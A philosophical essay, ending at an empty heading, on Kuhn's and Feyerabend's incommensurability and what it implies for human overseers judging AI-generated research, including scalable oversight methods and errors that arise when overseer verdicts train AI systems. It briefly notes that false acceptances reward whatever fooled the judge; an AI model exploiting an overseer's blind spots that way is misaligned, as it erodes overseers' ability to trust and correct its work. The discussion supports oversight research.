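# Paradigm incommensurability and judging work from a new conceptual framework

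## What incommensurability means and why it matters for judging AI research

In the philosophy of science, incommensurability is the lack of a common measure between rival scientific frameworks. Two works published in 1962 made the idea famous. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a deep change in theory work with different problems, concepts and standards, and so cannot settle their dispute by proof. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, used the word in an essay to make a narrower claim about the meanings of scientific terms.

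Kuhn wrote about the history of science, mostly astronomy, physics and chemistry. His argument now matters in practice because AI systems do a good share of some kinds of research, and the people who have to decide which results to trust learned what good research looks like from work that humans did.

The word "incommensurability" comes from Greek geometry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces it to Euclid's *Elements*. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2. If a unit fit *p* times into the diagonal and *q* times into the side, √2 would equal the fraction *p*/*q*, which we can take to be in lowest terms. Squaring gives *p*² = 2*q*², so *p* is even. Writing *p* as 2*k* gives *q*² = 2*k*²,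 so *q* is also even, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms.

The two lengths can still be compared, and the diagonal is plainly longer. A unit of one seventieth of the side fits into it 99 times with an error of less than a hundredth of a unit, and smaller units can come even closer. Kuhn meant his metaphor to allow for comparison too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he repeatedly said incommensurable theories can be compared and science is not irrational. Many readers took him to mean the opposite, and critics counted him and Feyerabend among "the worst enemies of science".

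### Kuhn's vocabulary

In the preface to his book, Kuhn describes a paradigm as an achievement that for a time gives a community of scientists its model problems and solutions. Newton's *Opticks*, which taught that light consists of particles, was one. Kuhn used the word loosely, and critics complained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a 1970 postscript clarified the narrow sense, which is a model piece of problem-solving. The wide sense covers everything a scientific community shares: its concepts, model solutions, problems and standards. The wide sense is more common and more useful for what follows, but the narrow sense explains where standards come from. Students learn a field by working through its model solutions, then judge new work largely by how well it resembles them. They can't reduce that sense of resemblance to rules, just as they can't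 write down rules for spotting a family likeness.

Normal science is research inside a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because the scientist expects a solution to exist and has a fair idea of what it will look like. For example, eighteenth-century physicists who accepted Newton's theory that light is made of particles looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which early wave theorists had not done.

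An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Roentgen was studying cathode rays when a chemically coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus began to glow. The cause was X-rays. Kuhn noted that accepted theory did not forbid them, but they violated expectations built into laboratory practice. Cathode ray equipment was common across Europe, so other physicists must have been producing the rays for some time without knowing it. Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists alive, at first called the discovery an elaborate hoax.

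Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away, and usually they are right to. Sometimes a few stubborn ones undermine confidence in the whole paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. If the community then replaces some or all of the paradigm with an incompatible one, that is a scientific revolution. The famous examples are associated with Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, but Kuhn also counted much smaller episodes. X-rays were revolutionary for specialists in radiation, while astronomers could simply add them to what they already knew. Similarly, an AI result can be revolutionary only within a small specialty and still be something its few qualified referees can't properly judge by their existing standards.

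### Three claims under one word

Kuhn at first put three separate claims under the heading of incommensurability.

One kind of incommensurability, which philosophers now call methodological, is the lack of shared, neutral standards. Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought poorly of his theory of gravity because it gave no mechanism for attraction across empty space, whereas Descartes had proposed that swirling matter pushed the planets along. A century later, Coulomb's law of electrical attraction also lacked a mechanism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody held this against him by then, and his equation's similarity to Newton's counted in its favour. Such disagreement can persist even among scientists who all value the same general virtues, such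 as accuracy and simplicity.

Another claim is that rival theories can use the same word for different concepts. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's counted the earth but not the sun, so "planet" referred to a different set of objects in each. Kuhn later developed this into what philosophers call taxonomic incommensurability, the claim that rival theories sort the same things into kinds that cannot be translated into each other.

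The last concerns perception. Kuhn held that training changes what a scientist sees. Looking at a weight swinging on a string, a follower of Aristotle saw an object falling with difficulty, while Galileo saw a pendulum. As evidence, Kuhn cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, including doctored ones such as a red six of spades. When the exposure was short, people almost always identified the doctored cards as ordinary ones, without apparent hesitation.

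Sankey (2006) notes in a short encyclopedia article, *Incommensurability*, that Feyerabend's version was about meaning from the start, and that Kuhn came to treat incommensurability as a matter of meaning, separate from the question of standards. The claims about standards and concepts are the two that bear on judging research by AI. The perceptual claim is the least relevant, since a referee mostly works from arguments, data and text, and much of modern science involves little observation by eye.

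These two problems need different remedies. A judge who misreads a new term can learn the vocabulary, but that won't change the mind of a judge who understands every term and still thinks the work answers the wrong question, or answers it in a way that should not count.

### Overseers and the work they judge

Kuhn came to the idea of incommensurability after misjudging Aristotle. As a physics student in the 1940s, he read Aristotle on motion and found passages that looked like nonsense, so Aristotle seemed to him an inexplicably bad scientist. When he realized that the Greek word translated as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change, he decided that Aristotle had been an excellent scientist. Kuhn had been a competent reader, but he had judged good work by the criteria of a framework it did not belong to.

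Kuhn was looking back at an older framework, whereas people who judge AI research may have to assess work from a framework newer than the one they trained in. An overseer is a person or group who judges an AI system's work in order to train the system, select among its outputs or rely on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, counts several kinds of people as overseers, including staff who can take control from a failing system. Kuhn's argument is relevant to another kind it includes, experts who evaluate single outputs.

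Scalable oversight is the study of methods, often using AI help, for judging AI work that people cannot easily judge alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two standard definitions, which differ on what makes the judging difficult. For Amodei and colleagues (2016), the difficulty was that scarce human attention must cover a lot of training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", for which more attention from the same people might not help.

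*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The proposed methods include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own answers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Bodkin and colleagues are themselves worried mostly about volume. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of such output will overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it passes beyond expert understanding.

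They may well be right about the order of events, but the two problems are different in kind. Hiring more reviewers with the same training would ease the problem of volume, which arises because overseers don't have time to read everything. It would not help with incommensurability, which, if Kuhn was right about it, could prevent even an overseer who reads everything carefully from judging the work properly.

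The second problem is most acute for superhuman science, meaning AI research that is better than the best human scientists could produce. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter asks what happens when AI systems make discoveries that humans cannot understand, and applies Kuhn's idea of incommensurable frameworks to these discoveries, with shifts between frameworks taking years or even months. Carter's opening example is chess. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended it in 2024, explaining that people could no longer beat the top programs and that making them stronger had little research value. But people can still agree on who won a chess game, even if they don't understand the moves. Many scientific claims have no such agreed outcome, or have one that takes decades to emerge.

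Kuhn asked how a community chooses between an old paradigm and its rival. An overseer trained in the old framework may also have to choose between two pieces of work that both belong to the new one, as if a follower of Ptolemy had to say which of two Copernican calculations was the competent one. This might be easier than choosing between the frameworks, since the judge does not have to give anything up, or harder, since the judge has no model solutions to compare the work with. Kuhn's claim of incommensurability does not settle whether such an overseer can tell good work from bad.

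### False rejection and false acceptance

An overseer can reject correct work (a false rejection) or approve incorrect work (a false acceptance). Kelvin's verdict on X-rays and geologists' opposition to continental drift were both false rejections. Kelvin was soon proved wrong, but the geologists' error lasted about forty years.

Outdated standards can cause either error. Kuhn recounts that chemists in the 1770s had a standard test for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and experience had taught them that any other gas would leave more. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each ran the test on the gas we now call oxygen, got a residue of about one volume, and took the gas for a form of common air. Both ran the test correctly, but it had been developed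 before oxygen was known, and none of its expected results indicated a new gas. Priestley later varied the proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained.

Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other. In an invented example, an overseer receives 100 pieces of work in an unfamiliar framework, and 20 of them are sound.

| | Sound work accepted | Unsound work accepted | False rejections | False acceptances |
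|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bar | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 12 | 4 |
| Lenient bar | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 4 | 24 |

If this overseer is told to be more open-minded, they accept eight more good results and twenty more bad ones. The sound share of what they accept falls from two thirds to 40%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much of the unfamiliar work is good. Lowering the threshold for acceptance reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas an overseer who gets better at telling good work from bad can reduce both. This tradeoff is also why resistance to new ideas is not simply a vice. Kuhn thought that the confidence that makes established scientists stubborn also makes normal science possible.

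*Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly says that for a human and a machine to work well together, the human should step in when an output is wrong and trust the system when it is working. By that standard, an overseer who blocks everything strange also fails.

Both errors spread further when the overseer's verdicts are used to train an AI system. A paper rejected by one journal can go to another, but a false rejection in training pushes the system towards work that suits the old criteria, and a false acceptance rewards whatever fooled the judge. Errors in a trained model are expensive to remove, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, because the developer has to retrain it, and they may go unnoticed.

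AI systems could do some of the judging. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey that uses Kuhn's vocabulary to describe AI agents in science, looks at agents that assess contested findings by breaking scientific merit into criteria such as novelty, soundness and evidential support. The survey recommends using them to structure human judgment rather than replace it. It also criticises how researchers evaluate such agents, which is often by their agreement with human judgments. That test is sensible when the humans are right, but if their standards are out of date, an AI reviewer that agreed with them perfectly would repeat all their false rejections.

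## Kuhn's argument that rival paradigms lack shared standards

Kuhn began his argument about standards with a comparison to politics. People who start a political revolution want to change institutions in ways that those institutions forbid. They can't use the institutions to settle the dispute and they recognise no higher authority, so they end up relying on mass persuasion, and often on force. Kuhn thought that scientists choosing between paradigms are in a similar position, at least as far as persuasion goes. The argument has four steps:

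1. Scientists who learn a paradigm pick up its theory, methods and standards together. They learn which problems are worth solving and what counts as solving them.
2. A revolution replaces the paradigm, so some of the problems and standards change along with the theory.
3. When the two sides argue, each judges both paradigms by standards that come partly from its own.
4. Each side therefore assumes some of what it is trying to establish, and neither can offer an argument that the other is logically bound to accept.

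Kuhn thought that a scientist arguing from inside a new paradigm can still show others what research would be like if they adopted it, and that this can be very persuasive. But someone who declines to adopt it has not made a mistake in logic. Kuhn wrote that the two sides share some premises and values, though too few to settle the matter, a qualification many of his readers missed. In his account, each paradigm more or less meets its own criteria and misses "a few of those dictated by its opponent".

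Even if supporters of rival paradigms agreed on what counts as a solution, their dispute would continue. No paradigm solves all of its problems, and no two paradigms leave exactly the same ones unsolved. Scientists therefore have to decide which problems it is more important to have solved, and Kuhn thought normal science gives them no way to decide.

### Gravity without a cause

Newton's theory of gravity is Kuhn's fullest example. Seventeenth-century scientists had only recently stopped explaining things by their "natures", such as by saying that a stone falls because its nature is to move towards the centre of the universe. Molière mocked such explanations with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A proper explanation now had to refer to the size, shape, position and motion of particles, which could affect each other only by contact.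 This rule led Descartes, Huygens, Wren and Wallis to study collisions, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion.

Gravity broke the rule, because an attraction that every piece of matter simply has, and that acts across empty space, looked much like the old idea that a stone has a tendency to fall. Scientists who kept to the rule could search for a hidden mechanism, as Newton did, or reject the theory, as many others did. But nobody found a mechanism, and physicists could not do without Newton's *Principia*, so by the middle of the eighteenth century almost all of them accepted that gravity was innate to matter. In the 1740s researchers on electricity could write of the attractive "virtue" of the electric fluid without being ridiculed.

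Kuhn argued that when Einstein later explained gravitational attraction, he returned physics, in this one respect, to something closer to the standards of Newton's predecessors. This makes it hard to say that standards had simply improved when physicists stopped asking for a mechanism, because taking up the demand again would also have to count as progress. A judge in 1700 who marked Newton down for the missing cause would have turned down the best physics of the age by applying a respectable rule with a good record.

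### Kuhn loss

A new theory sometimes fails to explain things that its predecessor explained, which philosophers call Kuhn loss. Chemists before Lavoisier expected a theory to account for the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic and others metallic. They believed that metals contained phlogiston, a substance released in burning, and that ores did not. This explained why metals resemble each other so much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's chemistry had no phlogiston and offered no other explanation for this resemblance. Kuhn says that for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not hold this sort of failure against a theory. In the twentieth century they went back to explaining colour and other qualities, and had great success with the help of quantum mechanics.

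Kuhn himself set limits on Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a new paradigm must solve most of the anomalies that discredited the old one and keep nearly all of the old one's ability to solve quantitative problems, but may lose some qualitative explanation. This is a large concession, because if rivals can nearly always compare their numerical results, they have a good deal of common ground, and Kuhn loss mostly affects disputes about whether a theory explains enough.

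### The charge of mob psychology

In the same chapter Kuhn wrote that when scientists choose a paradigm, "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". Many philosophers took this to mean that a theory is good if enough scientists can be talked into it.

The best-known version of the complaint came from Imre Lakatos, who wanted to improve on Karl Popper's view that science advances by testing and refuting theories. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos wrote that on Kuhn's account a crisis is "a contagious panic", there are no standards above the paradigms, and a scientific revolution is therefore "a matter for mob psychology". In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he called the change of paradigm a "mystical conversion".

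Dudley Shapere's criticism was less colourful and harder to answer. Shapere's 1964 review of Kuhn's book emphasised its relativist implications. Two years later Shapere took Kuhn to hold that scientists who switch paradigms as a group cannot have "good reasons of any kind" to switch. This reading is understandable, because if a paradigm settles what counts as a good reason, scientists can have good reasons for what they do inside a paradigm but none for moving to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers at the time regarded following rules as essential to rationality, so Kuhn's denial that scientists choose theories by rules sounded to them like a claim that science is irrational.

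Kuhn replied in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume and admitted that his own rhetoric was partly to blame. He pointed out that members of a mob abandon values they ordinarily hold, whereas scientists choosing between theories keep theirs. If the specialists in a field did behave like a mob, "then science is already past saving". They also can't believe whatever they like, even if they all agree, because most of their puzzles come from nature, which will not fit into just any set of concepts.

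Kuhn said he had only meant that a debate over theories differs from a proof. In a proof, both sides accept the premises and rules in advance, so they can retrace the steps until one of them has to admit a mistake. Scientists debating theories often disagree about the premises or how to apply them, and then they have to persuade each other. They do this with the same good reasons philosophers had always listed, such as accuracy and simplicity.

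This is a good reply to Lakatos. It works against Shapere only if those reasons carry over from one paradigm to the next. The 1962 chapter had seemed to put that in doubt, so Kuhn had to say more about what the two sides share.

### Five criteria and no formula

Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five characteristics of a good theory. Such a theory should be accurate, with consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in related fields. It should be broad in scope, extending well beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to relationships that nobody had noticed. Kuhn did not claim that the list was complete. He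 agreed with the traditional view that such criteria play a vital role when scientists choose between an established theory and a new one.

The criteria are vague, and they conflict. Both problems arose in choosing between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required a stationary earth. Simplicity depended on what one counted. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same amount of work in either system. But to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, such as why they sometimes seem to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared a great deal about this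 second kind of simplicity, though working astronomers, whose job was calculation, would more naturally have thought of the first.

Even accuracy, which Kuhn considered the most nearly decisive criterion, can favor one theory on some facts and its rival on others. Lavoisier's theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had hardly tried to explain, while the phlogiston theory accounted for why metals resemble one another. To choose between the theories on accuracy, a chemist had to decide which of these facts was more important to explain.

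Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, not rules. Scientists who share them can weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions without breaking any rule. In an invented example, two judges agree on how well an old and a new theory score out of ten on each criterion, but they give the criteria different weights.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Scope | Simplicity | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
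| Old theory's score | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| New theory's score | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Cautious judge's weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adventurous judge's weights | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The cautious judge multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and prefers the old theory by 7.15 to 5.9. The adventurous judge does the same and prefers the new one by 7.3 to 5.2. They agree on the facts, and both consider every criterion.

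Vague criteria can produce the same result even when the judges use the same weights. If both judges weight the five criteria equally, the new theory wins by 6.8 to 5.8. But if one judge thinks the new theory's fruitfulness is mostly promise so far and scores it 3 instead of 9, the new theory's total drops to 5.6 and the old theory wins for that judge.

The weights matter only because each theory is better on at least one criterion. If the new theory had also matched the old one on accuracy and consistency, no set of weights could have put the old theory ahead. Larry and Rachel Laudan called this dominance. Scientists don't actually add up scores, and the philosopher Samir Okasha has used a theorem about voting to argue that no acceptable rule for combining the criteria exists. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* examines his argument.

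Kuhn thought it was good that scientists weigh the criteria differently. Adopting a new theory is risky, but if everyone waited until it was clearly better, nobody would develop it far enough to become so. Science would also collapse if everyone took such risks. A community with both kinds of scientist spreads the risk among its members. Kuhn still wrote, in his reply to critics, that the choices early adopters make are "generally wrong".

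### How much the standards change

By 1977 Kuhn was saying that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are "permanent attributes of science", provided the list of values stays short and vague. McMullin points out in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* that this is a stronger claim than some of Kuhn's critics would make. Shapere and Larry Laudan, who had both accused Kuhn of subjectivism, hold that any of these values may change over time, though gradually and for reasons.

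Kuhn allowed that values change somewhat, but said they usually change later and less than theories do. If values changed as fast and as completely as theories, he argued, choosing a theory would amount to choosing values, and neither choice could justify the other.

McMullin tests this argument by asking what changed in each of Kuhn's revolutions. The discovery of X-rays was a shallow revolution, because nobody disputed how to test whether the rays were real. The chemical revolution went deeper and gave chemists a new theory and new problems, but McMullin finds that Priestley and Lavoisier applied much the same criteria, perhaps with different weights. Only the long change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's was deep enough to alter what counted as evidence and as a good theory. McMullin suggests it may have been the only revolution of its kind in the history of natural science. Quantum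 mechanics came close, since Bohr and Einstein disagreed about what good science was.

Deep revolutions are the hardest case for the view that scientists always have reasons both sides can recognise. McMullin argues that they had some such reasons even in these revolutions. Galileo, for example, first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offered an alternative with advantages that an Aristotelian might be persuaded to admit.

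Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) explains how scientists could justify a change in standards. On Kuhn's early account, a paradigm includes theories, methods for testing them, and aims that the methods are supposed to serve. If scientists replaced all three at once, they would have no basis left for justifying the change. Laudan replied that they change one part at a time and can use any of the three to criticise the others. For example, a successful theory can show that a method is too strict, and experience with a method can show that an aim is out of reach. Suppes's *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* praises the book's "excellent criticisms" of Kuhn and others who held that the parts change together.

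Newton's case, even as Kuhn tells it, fits Laudan's model rather well. Many physicists accepted the theory of gravity while they still believed that a proper explanation must work by contact, and they spent decades looking for a mechanism. They gave up that rule when the search kept failing and the theory kept working. Throughout, they wanted a theory that described the motions correctly, and this aim gave them a reason to drop the rule. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would see a new theory and a new standard of explanation, and might well conclude that physicists had jumped from one closed system to another.

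The change from a particle theory of light to a wave theory in the early nineteenth century, another of Kuhn's revolutions, also counts against the strong version of his argument. In Nola and Sankey's collection *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend* (2000), John Worrall discusses David Brewster, an eminent British optical scientist who refused to convert to the wave theory but openly admired its predictions. William Rowan Hamilton had used the theory to predict conical refraction, an effect nobody had seen, when a narrow ray passes in a particular direction through certain crystals. Humphrey Lloyd then found it by experiment.

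But Brewster did not think that successful predictions made the wave theory true. The theory required an undetectable ether that filled all of space, and it could not explain why some substances absorb light so selectively. One of them transmitted red light with refractive indices of 1.6272 and 1.6274 in flint glass, but absorbed red light with an index of 1.6273. Supporters of the wave theory admitted that they could not explain this, but replied that the theory had once had similar trouble with polarised light, and that solving that problem had led to new predictions, including Hamilton's.

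The two sides therefore agreed about which theory had predicted more, and agreed that this counted in its favour. They disagreed about whether the theory was true and which approach would do better in future. Kuhn would say that Brewster was not wrong to hold out. Worrall objects that a rational account of science "needs losers as well as winners", and should allow us to say that people like Brewster were mistaken. Either way, the two sides' standards differed much less than Kuhn's 1962 argument suggests.

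### Whether weights can be wrong

A weakness of the milder argument is that, if Kuhn's criteria are only values, a judge who gives consistency the most weight may be no more mistaken than someone who prefers tea to coffee. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects to calling the criteria "values", because people can legitimately hold contradictory values and the word suggests that scientists are free to choose their criteria. Sankey complains in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* that Kuhn gives no grounds for thinking that his values lead to knowledge.

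Kuhn did try to justify these criteria. One of his arguments was that the way scientists have behaved has improved knowledge, so they should carry on unless there is a better alternative. In 1983 he added that the criteria are part of what the word "science" means, so anyone who called a field scientific but less accurate than a non-science would be misusing the language. Nola and Sankey suspect that this is "theft over honest toil", which seems right. Even if an activity without these values is by definition not science, that gives us no reason to trust the results of science.

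McMullin's better answer is that science has two main goals, to predict accurately and to explain, and that the other criteria are mostly means to them. We can therefore ask whether simple or coherent theories have gone on to predict well, and whether there is any general reason to expect them to. On this view, a judge who puts great weight on a feature that has rarely accompanied later success is making an error that evidence could correct. The evidence won't produce a formula for weighing the criteria, though, and Sankey accepts that even reliable criteria leave scientists to judge which ones matter most in a particular case.

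### What follows for a judge

The milder of the two versions of Kuhn's argument is right that rival scientists usually share enough standards to give each other good reasons, but not enough to force agreement. The 1962 version is only partly right. Ideas about what counts as a proper explanation do change, and by Kuhn's own account these changes tend to come after the theory that calls for them.

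Because of that delay, the standards that would favor a new theory may not exist when early judges assess it. Scientists develop those standards only after working with the theory for some time, so early judges have to use the old ones. Even a judge who understands every term, and so avoids the difficulty that concerned Feyerabend, can apply the old standards conscientiously, make no apparent mistake, and still reject a theory that turns out well.

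The judge can still ask which criterion the verdict rests on. Worse predictions about things both sides can measure count seriously against a new theory, because accuracy is the criterion rivals are most likely to share. Conflict with accepted theories, or failure to answer an old question, is much weaker evidence against it. Copernicus, Newton and Lavoisier were all open to at least one of these two complaints, but so are most bad theories, so the judge can't simply ignore them.

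Waiting makes work from a new framework easier to judge, but may take too long. Kuhn believed that an uncommitted observer could nearly always tell an earlier theory from a much later descendant by comparing their predictions and the number of problems each solves. But he also said that the scientific community "cannot wait for history", and neither can an overseer who has to score an AI system's work this week.

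Kuhn's defence of science also relied on members of a community weighing the criteria differently, which spreads the risk of backing the wrong theory. That risk is no longer spread when a single overseer, applying one set of weights, provides the scores that train an AI system. Using several judges with different weights would restore some of the variety, unless their scores were averaged before training. Kuhn also wanted only specialists in the field to apply the criteria, which excluded even other scientists. His assurance that the group's judgment is the best available therefore doesn't extend to an overseer from outside the specialty, or from a specialty that the work has left behind.

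## Whether a new theory can be translated into the concepts of its judges

Kuhn's argument about standards assumes that the judge has understood the work. In his later writings he concentrated on taxonomic incommensurability, which can prevent that understanding. He wrote in *The Road Since Structure* (1990) that no other aspect of his 1962 book had concerned him as deeply as incommensurability. By then he used "incommensurable" to mean untranslatable, and only for the few places where two theories classify things differently.

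### Kinds that cannot overlap

Kuhn's later claim is about kind terms, which are words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that name a sort of thing. He held that they obey a no-overlap principle, under which two kinds can share members only if one contains the other. Dogs are mammals, because the kind "mammal" contains the kind "dog", but nothing is both a dog and a cat. When naturalists came across the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, they had to change what it took to be a mammal rather than just add a word to their list of animals.

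Anyone who tries to use "planet" in Ptolemy's sense and Copernicus's sense at once will break the principle.

| | In Ptolemy's system | In Copernicus's system |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Planets | Planets |
| Sun | Planet | Not a planet |
| Moon | Planet | Not a planet |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's kinds of planet share five members, but each also has members the other lacks, so neither contains the other. An astronomer can't keep both in one working vocabulary, because calling something a planet creates expectations about what it orbits. Ptolemy's planets go around the earth and Copernicus's go around the sun, so an astronomer who used both kinds would have conflicting expectations about Mars.

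A follower of Ptolemy who reads "planets travel around the sun" in the old sense, in which the sun and moon are planets and the earth is not, will take it to mean that the sun travels around itself. The sentence will also seem to mean that the moon circles the sun, and to leave out the earth. A judge who thought this was Copernicus's claim would rightly reject the claim as they understood it.

Replacing the word "planet" with a list of names helps a great deal, because "Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun" uses only words that both sides understand. But a Copernican who hears of a newly discovered planet can infer that it orbits the sun, and nobody can infer that from a list of six names. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn compared terms borrowed from another framework to the colour words that philosophers invent, which people can use to describe things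 but not to predict new cases.

Kuhn used "translation" in a strict sense, to mean replacing each sentence, by rule, with one that is true in the same circumstances. One of his examples, taken from the linguist John Lyons, is "the cat sat on the mat". No single French sentence is true in exactly the same cases, because French divides up floor coverings differently, and a translator has to choose between *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. French speakers can still understand what an English mat is. Such failures of translation are common and often harmless.

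Failures of translation are also local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could directly compare their predictions of where a planet would appear in the sky. Kuhn thought scientists could evaluate a theory that required a new vocabulary only if that vocabulary overlapped with the old one in major ways.

### Feyerabend's stronger version

Feyerabend applied the idea to fewer theories but made a stronger claim about them. He was concerned with universal theories, such as Newton's theory of gravitation, which scientists can test only by first deriving narrower laws. He thought planetary astronomy was not general enough, so he did not consider the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus incommensurable.

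Feyerabend argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* that a new universal theory changes the meanings even of words for observable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one of his examples, the sentence "the ball fell down". It means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place in an Aristotelian theory, but that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth in Newton's. Feyerabend concluded that such theories are "deductively disjoint", meaning that neither theory implies the other and that their predictions can neither agree with nor contradict each other.

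This put Feyerabend at odds with the leading philosophers of science of his time. Ernest Nagel held that when a wider theory absorbs an older one, the laws of the older theory follow logically from the new one. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain something is to deduce it. If scientists took these accounts as rules, they would accept a new theory only if they could deduce all the old theory's successes from it. Feyerabend complained that no new universal theory could pass this test once the words had changed meaning, so the rule would block the advances it was supposed to encourage.

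Another of his arguments for the same conclusion is better because it doesn't depend on any view about meaning. Suppose a new theory agrees with the old one wherever experimenters have tested the old one, and differs everywhere else. The evidence so far supports both equally. Someone who rejects the new theory because it contradicts the old one has no factual reason for doing so, and is favouring the theory that "was there first".

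Newton's and Einstein's theories show how small the difference between two theories' predictions can be. In relativity, a body's momentum is larger than Newton's value by a factor of 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For the earth, which orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, the factor exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion. Newton's theory could therefore pass a great many tests without supporting his exact formula over Einstein's. Feyerabend accepted that a new theory has to agree with its predecessor wherever the predecessor has been tested, within the tests' margin of error. This is close to Kuhn's demand that a new paradigm keep nearly all of the old one's quantitative successes.

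### An experiment that decided anyway

Matching the old numbers can keep a new theory under consideration but can't show that it is better. Feyerabend thought an experiment could show that a new theory is better even if it is incommensurable with the old one. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid.

Classical thermodynamics described heat without mentioning atoms. Its second law ruled out any machine that keeps itself moving just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle does more or less that, but Feyerabend argued that nobody could have discovered this by testing thermodynamics on its own. An experimenter would have had to follow the particle's exact path, work out how much energy it spent against the fluid's resistance, and show that the fluid had lost a matching amount of heat, but nobody could make these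 measurements.

The refutation came through a rival, the kinetic theory, according to which heat is the motion of molecules. On this theory the particle jitters because molecules hit it unevenly from different sides. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far it should wander. In modern notation, the average squared distance it moves along one direction in a time *t* is

⟨*x*²⟩ = 2*Dt*, with *D* = *kT* / (6π*ηr*),

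where *T* is the temperature, *η* is the fluid's viscosity, *r* is the particle's radius and *k* is a constant relating temperature to molecular energy. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, should typically move about seven thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. It should take four minutes, not two, to move twice as far. Jean Perrin measured such movements under a microscope and confirmed the prediction.

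Scientists had known about Brownian motion for decades, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend argued that it became evidence against classical thermodynamics only once they could interpret it using the kinetic theory. The kinetic theory won because it correctly predicted something the old theory could not explain, and nobody had to derive contradictory predictions from the two theories. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable alternatives, since some faults in an accepted theory can't be found without them.

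That conclusion seems right, but the example supports Kuhn's local version of incommensurability better than Feyerabend's. Perrin's result depended on a microscope, a clock and a thermometer, and a physicist who did not believe in atoms could read all of them. Perhaps "temperature" meant different things to the two sides, but they would have read the same number off the same thermometer. Sankey reports that Shapere asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals at all. Feyerabend answered that they describe incompatible realities. This may be enough to make them rivals, but a judge still needs something to check, and in Perrin's case it was a distance that both sides could measure.

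### Davidson's objection

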